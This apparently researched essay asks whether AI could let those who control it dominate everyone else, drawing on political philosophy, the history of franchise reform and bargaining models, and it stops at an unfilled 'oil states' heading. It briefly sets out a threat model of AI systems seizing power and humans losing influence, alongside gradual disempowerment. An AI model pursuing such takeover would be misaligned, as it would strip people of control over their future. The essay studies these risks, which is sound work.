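# Could AI let those who control it dominate everyone else? Power, history and the proposed safeguards

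## What does "might makes right" mean, and what is the worry about AI?

People use the saying "might makes right" to make two different claims. The descriptive claim is that the strong get their way, whatever anyone thinks of it. The moral claim is that strength also justifies what the strong do, so the weak have no grounds for complaint. Someone can accept the descriptive claim with regret and still reject the moral one. Without qualification, the saying is best read as the descriptive claim.

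Rulers have always been few, and they have needed soldiers, workers, taxpayers and clerks. This gave the people they ruled some leverage, meaning something they could withhold or inflict to make the powerful take account of them. The worry about AI is that if AI systems could do the fighting, the work and the administration, whoever controls those systems might no longer need other people, who would then lose that leverage.

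### The descriptive claim and the moral claim

The classic statement of the descriptive claim comes from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and over three thousand soldiers against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. Before attacking, the Athenian envoys met the island's leaders in private and proposed to leave justice out of the discussion. They said they would not pretend that they had a right to their empire or that Melos had wronged them. They told the Melians that justice is open to argument only when both sides are equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", in Richard Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914).

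The Athenians claimed no right to do any of this. They said that ruling wherever one can is a law of nature, that it was in force before them, and that the Melians would follow it too if they had the same power. The Athenians had barred the Melians from talking about justice, so the Melians appealed to interest instead. They argued that everyone gains from a custom that lets people in danger appeal to what is fair, and that Athens would want that custom when its own empire fell. The Athenians were not persuaded. The episode, which Fordham University hosts in full, ends with the Melians surrendering after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

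The Athenians also explained why they could not leave Melos alone. Their subjects elsewhere would take a neutral island as a sign of weakness, and the Athenians feared a revolt by those subjects more than defeat by Sparta. So the strong did take account of weaker people who could hurt them, but the Melians had no comparable threat to make and nothing comparable to offer.

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, defends a related view, that justice is nothing other than the interest of the stronger. He says every government makes laws that suit itself, tells its subjects that obeying them is just, and punishes anyone who disobeys. Socrates objects that rulers make mistakes about their own interest. He adds that a real craft such as medicine serves the patient, not the doctor, so ruling, if it is a craft, should serve the ruled. Thrasymachus replies that this is like believing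 shepherds fatten sheep for the good of the sheep.

Scholars still argue about whether Thrasymachus means to make the moral claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* reads him as mostly debunking justice. On this reading, he thinks talk of justice is a tool that rulers use on the ruled, and that just people are dupes. He still calls the tyrant unjust while praising him, which would be odd if he thought strength made everything right. Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, makes the moral claim openly. He sees the strong taking from the weak among animals and states, where he thinks convention has no hold, and concludes that nature has shown us what justice is. Modern readers tend to reject the step from what happens to what ought to happen. Socrates objects instead that the many, whom Callicles despises as weak, are in practice stronger than the gifted few, since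 by Callicles' own account they hold the few down.

The best short reply to the moral claim comes from Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau argues that force is a physical power, and that giving way to it is an act of necessity or at most of prudence, not a duty. If force did create right, the right would pass to whoever next had the greater force, and people could legitimately disobey as soon as they could get away with it. Such a right would add nothing to the force behind it, because it would disappear when the force failed. In Rousseau's example, a robber with a pistol stops someone at the edge of a wood. The victim has to hand over his purse, but if he could manage to keep it, he would have no obligation in conscience to give it up.

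That pretty much refutes the moral claim. The descriptive claim still stands, since the robber still gets the purse. But Rousseau also makes a descriptive point in the same chapter: "The strongest is never strong enough to be always the master", unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. Rulers can't rely on force alone forever, so they need people to believe that they ought to obey.

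### Why the few have needed the many

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had made much the same observation some twenty years earlier, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He was surprised that the few govern the many so easily. Force is always on the side of the governed, he reasoned, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the beliefs that the government is to everyone's general advantage, that these particular rulers have a right to power, and that there is a right to property.

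Hume argued that even a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man's physical strength doesn't reach far. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, and those others need some reason to obey besides fear of him. Hope of reward also depends on authority, since people look for favours only from a man who already has it or seems likely to get it. Hume applied this to the most military despotisms as well as to free governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

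The worry is that AI could replace the guards. A machine that carries out its controller's instructions has no opinion for the controller to win. If such machines could do what the praetorians did, a ruler could exert force beyond his own physical strength without depending on what armed men thought of him. Hume's maxim, which he applied to every government that had ever existed, would no longer be true.

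But Hume's maxim gives ordinary people little reassurance, because it could hold in a state where the guards are content and everyone else suffers. It is a separate, historical question whether wider populations gained a share of power because rulers needed other people.

### Power, domination and power concentration

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* borrows a very broad sense of "power" from earlier work on AI risk, in which power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, as money does. It then distinguishes power-to from power-over. A person has power-to to the extent that they can do a broad range of things, and power over someone else to the extent that they can get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-over is not always objectionable. A good basketball coach has plenty of it over players who have agreed to it and who benefit.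 A person can also gain power-to while falling under someone's power-over, as when a worker gets a brilliant AI assistant that its maker can switch off.

The standard word for the objectionable kind of power-over is domination, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to define it. Under his original definition, quoted in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving or manipulating someone about it, and credibly threatening any of these. He uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, so a dominating power need not be wicked.

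Domination means being subject to someone who can interfere with you at will, whether or not they do so. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Pettit thinks the worker has latitude but still lacks freedom, because the employer is ultimately in charge. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point with a doorkeeper. All the doors in front of you may be open, but if the doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes, you walk through with his permission.

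Almost everybody can interfere with somebody, so this could sound absurdly demanding if Pettit did not limit it in two ways. He cares mainly about basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. And he asks only for enough security in those liberties that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides most of this security, though social norms can provide some.

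Domination can exist between two people in a small shop, but power concentration involves a whole society, or the world, in which very few people can make the important decisions and nobody else can stop or remove them. The fullest popular account of how AI might bring this about is *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It notes that today no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, which is very unequal but far from a handful of people deciding everything. Even seizing one powerful government would not by itself concentrate power this much, since no single institution now makes all the important decisions.

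None of this requires AI systems with ambitions of their own. In an AI takeover, the systems themselves seize power and humans as a group lose their influence over the future of civilisation. In power concentration among humans, a few people keep that influence and everyone else loses it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls this second problem "Humans vs Humans" and asks who will control the people who control the AI. He thinks the fear of takeover has drawn attention away from this problem, though he presents his worst case as a tail risk, not a forecast. The two dangers overlap, because some of the same conditions would help either a rogue system or a human with an obedient one. But a fix for one can fail to fix the other. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants lowers the risk of takeover, but it would also be useful to a would-be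 dictator.

### The argument in five premises

Three technical terms come up in almost every version of the argument. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems.

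The argument itself goes like this:

1. Rulers have shared power largely because they needed other people.
2. AI can replace those people.
3. Few people will control the AI.
4. Those few, if unchecked, would use their control badly or keep it for a very long time.
5. No other restraint will hold.

If all five are true, a very small group comes to dominate everyone else, with terrible or very long-lasting results.

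There are old versions of the historical claim about why rulers shared power. Rousseau remarked that a king gets his living from his subjects rather than feeding them. Thrasymachus' shepherd has a selfish reason to keep his flock alive. In the modern version given by 80,000 Hours, happier and healthier people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so governments have reasons of their own to look after them. The claim includes the word "largely", so someone could accept that rulers' needs played a part but reject the claim because they think ideas, religion or law mattered more.

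Replacing people here means automating jobs and also doing without the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation a ruler has had to secure. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, there would be nobody to convince. Carvalho expects that a country's output, innovation and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. This could happen even if AI didn't outperform humans at everything, as long as it was good enough that a strike, a mutiny or a tax revolt no longer hurt the ruler.

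The worry depends on only a few people controlling the AI. If everyone had AI of equal strength, people who had lost their leverage as workers might get some back as owners. Those who expect few controllers point out that frontier models are expensive and that companies already use some models without releasing them. Carvalho adds that a company can sell AI services anywhere in the world, so a few firms could end up controlling much of the world's cognitive labour. An intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, could also put one developer far ahead of the rest.

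The premise about bad use or long duration covers two ways things could go wrong. The controllers might be cruel or reckless, or they might use their AI to entrench themselves, in which case even moderately bad rule could do enormous harm by never ending. On Pettit's view, people who live at the mercy of others are already unfree, so something is wrong before either happens. A follower of Pettit could therefore object to the outcome without this premise, but anyone who wants to call the outcome a catastrophe needs it.

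The last premise covers everything else that might stop the controllers: constitutions, courts, elections, rival companies, rival states, their own consciences, and AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders. This premise is easy to overlook, but the argument depends heavily on it, because rulers might lose every selfish reason to share power and still be bound by the law. Those who fear an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters, have to believe that none of these restraints would stop one.

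The argument works only if all five premises are true, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 17% chance. Even that is far too high to ignore, given what the conclusion says.

### Two proposed remedies

Wide access means letting everyone use strong AI, through cheap commercial services or open-weight models. It challenges the premise that few people will control the AI. 80,000 Hours describes one way this might happen without anyone planning it, in which continued fierce competition among AI companies keeps giving consumers smarter models, and the gaps in capability between people shrink as a result. A company can cut off customers of its commercial service, but it can't take back open-weight parameters that someone has already downloaded, though that person still needs the compute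 to run them.

Basic-needs provision guarantees people enough income, goods or services to live on, whether or not they work. The best-known form is universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Basic-needs provision does not change who controls the AI. It is meant to help people survive when they can no longer earn a living or bargain with their labour. Its effect on domination depends on who can end the guarantee. If those who control the AI could stop the payments whenever they liked, the recipients would still be dominated in Pettit's sense, even though they had enough to eat.

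## Did people gain power because rulers needed them?

The argument's first premise, that rulers shared power largely because they needed other people, predates today's AI systems. *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016) relied on it to warn that automation could turn elites against democracy.

Rulers have needed people to fight for them, to refrain from revolting, and to tell them what there was to tax. The evidence that these needs led rulers to give up power is much stronger in some cases than in others.

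### Cheap weapons and mass armies

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, is the best-known statement of the claim that political power follows weapons. Orwell thought the urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody can counter it.

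Orwell's main example was the musket. It worked fairly well and people could make it almost anywhere, so any government had to take a popular uprising seriously. He thought this made the success of the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for independence. Then came tanks and bombers, which only industrial states could build in quantity. Orwell counted five states able to fight a large-scale war in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the atom bomb to continue the trend. A few super-states would tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and the people they ruled would lose all power to revolt.

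Part of this forecast was very good, since the nuclear powers have not used the bomb on one another. But democracy spread after 1945, when it should have shrunk if the rule were right, because the leading weapons became even harder to make. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reviews the literature on why democracies arise and last. He notes that more people live under democratic governments today than ever before, although many of those governments have recently become less democratic.

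The rule also fits history before the musket poorly. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, repeats the standard account that gunpowder ended the dominance of armoured horsemen and gave ordinary people a chance at power. A commenter objected that longbowmen, pikemen and gunners were beating cavalry convincingly by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed.

The number of people needed to use a weapon seems to be a better guide to its political effect than its cost. A weapon gives people leverage over a ruler if the ruler needs many of them to use it. Another commenter on the same essay suggests that poorer Athenians owed their political rights to the trireme, a warship that needed a skilled crew of rowers. Orwell listed tanks and battleships as tyrannical weapons, yet the states that fought with them in the two world wars needed more people than any earlier states.

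Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied when and why states came to need so many soldiers. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, so a large one had to keep moving or starve, and an army of millions would have starved very quickly. Railways removed that limit by carrying supplies to the troops. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made huge armies less useful.

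The study uses data from 443 country-years of war among thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and compares each country with itself over time. After 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher, compared with an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more soldiers. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms, had little effect on mobilization across the great powers as a group. Even in France, the army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as the army of 1812.

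The railway result is fairly strong. Onorato and colleagues point to evidence that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways, and that governments that did so then laid less new track than others. This counts against the objection that states built railways because they wanted big armies. The result about the end of mass armies is shakier. They used the acquisition of cruise missiles as a proxy for long-range weapons, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if one leaves out the two world wars.

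The bigger problem with using this study to explain democracy is that it only explains the size of armies. A further argument is needed to link armies to votes. It is that a state can't easily afford to hire millions of soldiers at market wages, so it conscripts them, eventually including middle-class men, and offers political rights in return for the danger. Von Knebel accepts this argument, and notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Onorato and colleagues did find that democracies at war put a larger share of their people under arms, by a little over one percentage point. But that could be because voters are more willing to fight, rather than because soldiers win the vote.

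Their own table of conscription dates fits poorly with the idea that rulers gave people political power in exchange for military service. Prussia made conscription universal in 1813, Russia in 1874 and China in 1953, and none of these states gave its conscripts real control of the government in return. Britain had no conscription until 1916, but Parliament had already widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. A need for conscripts can't explain those reforms, though it may help explain why Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918.

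### Fear of revolt

British politicians gave a different reason at the time. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first of these reforms in 1831, he said that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that his purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) built a theory around this motive to explain why an elite would give the vote to poor people who would use it to tax the rich.

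Their model starts with an elite that holds all the political power and a poor majority that holds none. In most years the poor can't organise a revolt, so the elite has no reason to share anything. Occasionally, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war, revolt becomes possible. If the poor revolt, the elite loses everything and the poor take the country's wealth, minus what the fighting destroys. To prevent a revolt, the elite has to offer the poor more than they would get by revolting.

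The elite's cheaper option is to keep power and pay the poor for as long as the danger of revolt lasts. But everyone can see that the payments will stop when the danger passes. This is a commitment problem, because a promise to keep paying isn't credible when the elite will later be free, and tempted, to break it. In the model, the poor value the offer at what they would get under democracy, minus all the payments they expect to lose in calm years. If dangerous years are rare, those losses cover nearly every future year, and the offer is worth so little that the poor revolt anyway. The elite's remaining option is to give them the vote. A poor majority then sets the taxes in calm years as well as dangerous ones, so the poor don't have to rely on the elite's goodwill.

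On this argument, the elite has to extend the vote only if the threat of revolution is rare enough. If the threat comes back often enough, money will do, because people can believe the elite's promise to keep paying. A very well-organised working class might therefore get welfare instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck's government set up a welfare state while the old elite kept control. German men could vote, but landlords controlled the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers.

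Something similar happened in East Asia after the Second World War. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared that communism would spread from China, so they redistributed land. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949. Neither country became a democracy until much later. So people who frighten their rulers can win a better living without winning power, but the improvement then lasts only while the rulers have a reason to continue it.

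The historical evidence covers Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. It mostly compares the timing of reforms with the timing of unrest, and the two match well. Britain's 1832 reform followed two decades of riots, including the Luddite riots and the Swing riots of 1830, but still left about 23 million people without a vote and only 813,000 with one. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need. A sharp recession and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866 followed, and the next year Parliament passed a reform that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, but its Conservatives still agreed to reform in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and large workers' protests at home.

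Acemoglu and Robinson also test their account against two rivals. One is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded elites that everyone deserved a vote. That doesn't easily explain why German and Swedish elites, who had access to the same books, took so much longer to be convinced than British and French ones. The other is that politicians widened the vote to win elections. The obvious example is Benjamin Disraeli, whose Conservatives passed the 1867 reform after opposing a milder one. But the reform added far more voters in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in their rural strongholds, and they lost the next election. The party seems more likely to have been making the best of a change it couldn't stop.

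This is a strong case, but four countries are a small sample, and Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the American evidence is more mixed. They also posted a correction to the paper (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), which is a reason for caution about its exact results. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later concluded in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy doesn't reliably reduce inequality, although the link from votes to redistribution looks convincing in Britain, where taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. If the poor often fail to use the vote to take money from the rich, elites may have had less to fear from extending it than the theory assumes.

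Another weak point is the paper's assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. Its own history section includes a counterexample in France, where the revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, the authorities took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that it is relatively hard to exclude people again once they have the vote and have formed parties. That seems right for most of modern history. But the vote would protect people no better than payments do if an elite could cancel it just as easily.

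Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen ran a wider test of the theory in 2014, which Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, cites as its empirical counterpart. They studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made suffrage reform more likely. They used events abroad to measure the threat of revolt because reform can itself affect unrest at home, by calming people down or encouraging them to ask for more. But a revolution abroad also gives reformers an example to copy, so the result can't fully separate the threat of revolt from the appeal of democracy.

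Von Knebel is more sceptical about revolt. He finds little correlation worldwide between gun ownership and democracy, though one theory holds that rulers accept democracy because they fear armed citizens. Libyans had 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to bring down Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory answer that citizens don't have to be able to win, as long as fighting them would do the ruler serious harm. Von Knebel still thinks it unlikely that elites accepted democracy because they feared losing power or their lives.

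Von Knebel's evidence is good against the idea that private guns won people power, but much weaker against the idea that the threat of revolt did. The British crowds of 1866 didn't need to outgun the army, because a crowd can stop a city from working and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on it. We also can't learn much from modern gun ownership about what frightened a British cabinet in 1831. And von Knebel deliberately set revolutions aside and concentrated on changes that rulers started or helped along, which makes fear look less important than it was.

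### Rulers who had to ask

Much older forms of shared power may have arisen because rulers didn't know how much their subjects could pay. A ruler who wants to tax a harvest has to know how big it was, and the farmers have a reason to understate it. If he guesses too high, they hide their grain or go hungry, and if he guesses too low, he loses revenue. One solution is to govern with a council of people who know the land. They tell him what the community can pay, and they get a say in what he does.

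Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage, who also worked on the mass-army study, tested this idea in *The Origins of Early Democracy* (2020) using the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which draws on anthropologists' detailed descriptions of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. They reasoned that a ruler has more trouble judging output from a distance where the quality of farmland varies a lot from place to place, and they found that councils were more common in such areas. The study's main weakness is that it correlates land with institutions and doesn't directly measure what any ruler knew. A council was also far from universal suffrage, since it might include only the heads of leading families.

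Ahmed and Stasavage point out that a ruler could solve the same problem by building a bureaucracy. With enough officials to survey the fields and record the yields, he had less reason to consult anyone. So rulers were finding substitutes for people's cooperation thousands of years ago, and people who had a say only because of what they knew could lose that say.

Industrial economies made rulers and employers depend on people's knowledge in another way, because industry needed workers who could read and calculate. Von Knebel thinks this helped to make mass education, and with it some redistribution, attractive to the powerful. But he also recognizes that schooling a population takes decades to produce a return, and that the benefit is spread so widely that no single factory owner gains much. An elite might therefore collectively need educated workers even though none of its members is willing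 to pay for their schooling.

### When the strong limited themselves

But rulers haven't always been entirely selfish. The best example is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when British merchants dominated it and British colonies grew sugar with slave labour. The navy then spent some sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trading. In a 1999 study of the campaign, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

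Enslaved Africans had almost no way of making a British government pay attention to them, so Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade is hard to explain if power only ever goes to people who can withhold or threaten something. Kaufmann and Pape credit a religious movement whose members thought slavery was a sin, and whose support British governments needed in a closely divided Parliament. The abolitionists weren't acting from self-interest, and their moral ideas did constrain the government, but partly because they could threaten its majority. If nobody at home had been able to do that, it is much less clear that the navy would have sailed.

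Women's suffrage is another hard case. British women won the vote in two stages, in 1918 and 1928, and Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changing attitudes were the main cause. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and David Lloyd George's house, and Emmeline Pankhurst, one of their leaders, believed Parliament would respond only to terror. But no one seriously expected them to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites had less reason to resist because votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor. That may be true, but it is a large exception, because half the adult population gained the vote mainly through a change in people's views about what was fair.

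Democracy has also survived the loss of one of the needs that may have produced it. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer drafted. This is easier to explain if institutions tend to outlast the needs that produced them than if, as a crude version of the theory holds, people keep exactly as much power as their usefulness gives them. Once people have votes, parties and courts, anyone who wants to exclude them has to fight all of those at once.

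Still, this is an easier test than it looks, because both governments still needed taxpayers, workers and army volunteers, and their people could still strike or riot. The survival of both democracies shows that democracy doesn't need conscription, but not that it could do without every kind of leverage at once.

### Five thousand years of dictatorship

There is also a pessimistic argument that doesn't require any theory of why democracy arose. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred or so nearly all of them were dictatorships. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. If this were all you knew, you would have little reason to be confident that democracy will be common a thousand years from now. Social trends that last a couple of centuries sometimes reverse. European witch-hunting, for example, took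 off in the sixteenth century and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth.

The objection is that, instead of looking at how long states have been dictatorships, one could look at other social trends that had already lasted two centuries and count how many continued. The spread of Christianity and the spread of Islam, for example, have lasted far longer. Saying that such trends "often" reverse isn't very informative without a count, because "often" could mean one in twenty. And anyone who lists trends from memory will tend to pick those that support their view.

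This objection seems right, and it makes the long record fairly weak evidence. The record does show that states can last for thousands of years without sharing power, so we shouldn't assume that democracy develops naturally as civilisations age. But most of those dictatorships ruled farming societies. Their relevance to the future depends on whether industrial conditions made democracy possible and whether those conditions are about to end, which brings back the question of what rulers needed.

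### How much of the premise survives

The claim that rulers shared power largely because they needed other people is about right for how poor men gained the vote in nineteenth-century Europe, if "needed" includes needing them not to revolt. Fear of disorder explains the timing of those reforms better than the rival theories do. But the claim is too strong if it is meant to cover everyone who ever gained power. It doesn't fit women's suffrage well, and Orwell's rule about cheap weapons fits the history too loosely to support the claim.

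A more modest version is better supported. Rulers have rarely given lasting power to a group when nobody, inside the group or outside it, could make them worse off for refusing. This leaves room for conscience, which plainly moved the abolitionists, and for groups with no leverage of their own to gain power through allies. But it still gives reason to worry about a technology that could weaken both a group and its allies at once.

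The history is harder to apply to power that people already have, because the evidence is mostly about how they won it. A constitution can outlast the bargain that produced it. No modern democracy has been through a time when its rulers stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once. States that depend on oil revenue come closest, but most of them had no established democracy to lose. So someone could accept the modest version of the premise and still think that established democracies would survive automation.

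## What happens to people's leverage when machines do the work?

The argument's second premise is that AI can replace people. The economic half of this premise concerns workers and taxpayers, who can hurt a ruler by going on strike or refusing to pay taxes. They can get more in return for their work and taxes if stopping would hurt the ruler more, or if it would be harder for the ruler to force them to continue.

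### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a small elite runs a country and cares only about itself. Everyone else threatens to stop cooperating unless they get a share of what the country produces. If the elite refuses, it can either put up with the strikes and unpaid taxes, at cost W, or pay for enough force to make people back down, at cost R. It will pick whichever is cheaper, so the most it will concede is the smaller of the two costs, min(W, R).

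Suppose a country produces 100 units a year before automation. If people refused to cooperate, the elite would lose 60 units. Repressing them would use up 30, so the elite will concede up to 30. After automation, the country produces 1,000 units, but machines do nearly all of the work and much of the policing. The elite would now lose only 5 units if people refused to cooperate, and repression would use up 3, so it will concede up to 3. Ordinary people can now extract at most 0.3% of output, down from 30%, which is a tenth of the amount they could extract before, even though the country produces ten times as much.

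Either change alone would have removed most of people's leverage. If strikes became harmless but repression still cost 30, the ceiling would be 5. If repression became cheap but a strike still cost 60, the ceiling would be 3. So people keep their leverage only if they are both hard to replace and hard to coerce. Athens is an extreme case, since its economy depended on slaves, but they had no say in government.

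The model also slightly overstates ordinary people's leverage, because it assumes that they can act together. A strike works only if each worker expects the others to join. Ova argues that city squares and single-channel broadcasting helped people coordinate because everyone could see what everyone else was seeing. Personalised feeds don't provide this, and in Ova's model people who get their information from them revolt only when conditions are extreme. This result comes from a model rather than from measurement, but it suggests that people's leverage could shrink before machines take any jobs.

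The most questionable assumption is that the elite cares only about itself. After automation, restoring people's old 30 units would take only 3% of output, so even a slightly generous elite might do it. But people would then depend on the elite's goodwill, which it could withdraw at any time.

### What votes, property and promises would change

Suppose instead that citizens keep an enforceable vote, and a majority chooses to tax output at 20%. They get 200 units, however little a strike would hurt. The vote has to be enforceable because somebody must collect the tax from people who don't want to pay it. If the elite could cancel elections for 3 units, the vote would be worth no more to citizens than the threat of a riot. The vote protects citizens to the extent that it remains hard to override, perhaps because officials and soldiers would refuse to help.

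Owning capital could help too. If nearly all income went to the owners of the machines, and ordinary people owned a tenth of the machines, they would receive about 100 units a year without having to bargain for it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can), argues that labour-replacing AI would make human work matter less relative to the other inputs to production. In the essay, "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. Ownership is a legal right, so an elite that can ignore elections could presumably confiscate shares, though it would have some reason to leave property law alone if its own wealth consisted of shares.

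Another difficulty is that people have leverage before automation but would need the money afterwards. The elite could promise today to share the 1,000 units later, but once the machines were running it could break the promise at a cost of 3. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a milder form of this commitment problem, because the danger of revolt returns now and then, so the poor can expect some payments. If automation removed the danger for good, a promise of future payments would be worth almost nothing. People who expect to lose their leverage would do better to use it early and ask for things that are hard to take back.

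### Who would end up with the power?

Carvalho gives the bleakest account of how elites might stop needing other people. Even feudal lords, he points out, depended on the people beneath them. A lord specialised in violence, so he needed peasants to grow his food, as well as a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. He thinks AI and capable robots could end this mutual dependence between classes for the first time. Elites would then have no material reason to pay for other people's schools, hospitals or basic income, and might undo the welfare reforms of the twentieth century.

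Carvalho illustrates this with a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes this activity at several points. If the family converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food on its own land and run its household, it no longer buys or sells anything, and the state loses all of those taxes. The example shows less than he suggests, since a government could still tax the land and the factory if it wanted to and was strong enough to make the family pay.

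Carvalho also expects the AI industry to gain the leverage that workers lose. Mass unemployment would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed support, so governments would have to raise the money from companies and capital instead. The AI industry could then bargain over how it was spent. Strikes have been workers' main weapon, and AI companies could do something Carvalho likens to a national strike by refusing to serve a particular firm or country.

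Repression may already be getting easier. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress it. This is some of the better evidence for his account, since most of the rest is about technology that doesn't exist yet.

Carvalho adds a mechanism that could make people easier to replace even if AI stopped improving. For example, a program might go from beating half of human coders to beating 85% of them, which leads some students to decide not to learn to code. If enough students do this, the next generation of coders is worse, and the same program now beats 95% of them. How far this would go depends on how readily people give up on skills, and he has no measurement of that. But nobody would have to force people to give up their leverage this way,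 because each person would have sensible reasons to do it.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on incentives than on how elites live. They start from much the same selfish reasons for looking after people as 80,000 Hours does, the money people bring in and the threat they pose, and apply them to companies as well as states. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine argue that the state would then have no financial reason to fund schools, even though parents may well still want human teachers. This is their answer to the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Their argument seems right, though parents who can vote give a government another reason to fund schools.

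Neither of these accounts depends on AI systems having power of their own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could well end up with most of it. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they distinguish two kinds of alignment. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people implicitly, because they need people to run. For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so an economy that ignored people would have had few workers and few customers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that most alignment is implicit, and that we don't notice it because it has always been there.

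In their account, people can lose power without anyone planning to take it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI make the decisions, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying for more. By the end, owners and ministers may be approving decisions they no longer understand. There might be no small group of humans making the important decisions, so this would not be power concentration in the usual sense.

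This disagreement matters a lot for policy. Carvalho wants governments to use competition law to stop a few companies from gaining too much power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition is a large part of the problem, and more competing companies could lead humans to hand over decisions faster.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. If the ceiling after automation in the example were 40 instead of 3, people could get more than their old 30 units, but at most 4% of output. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Many people would gladly accept relative disempowerment in exchange for the wealth, but once they had lost their influence, they would find it hard to prevent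 absolute disempowerment.

### What oil states show

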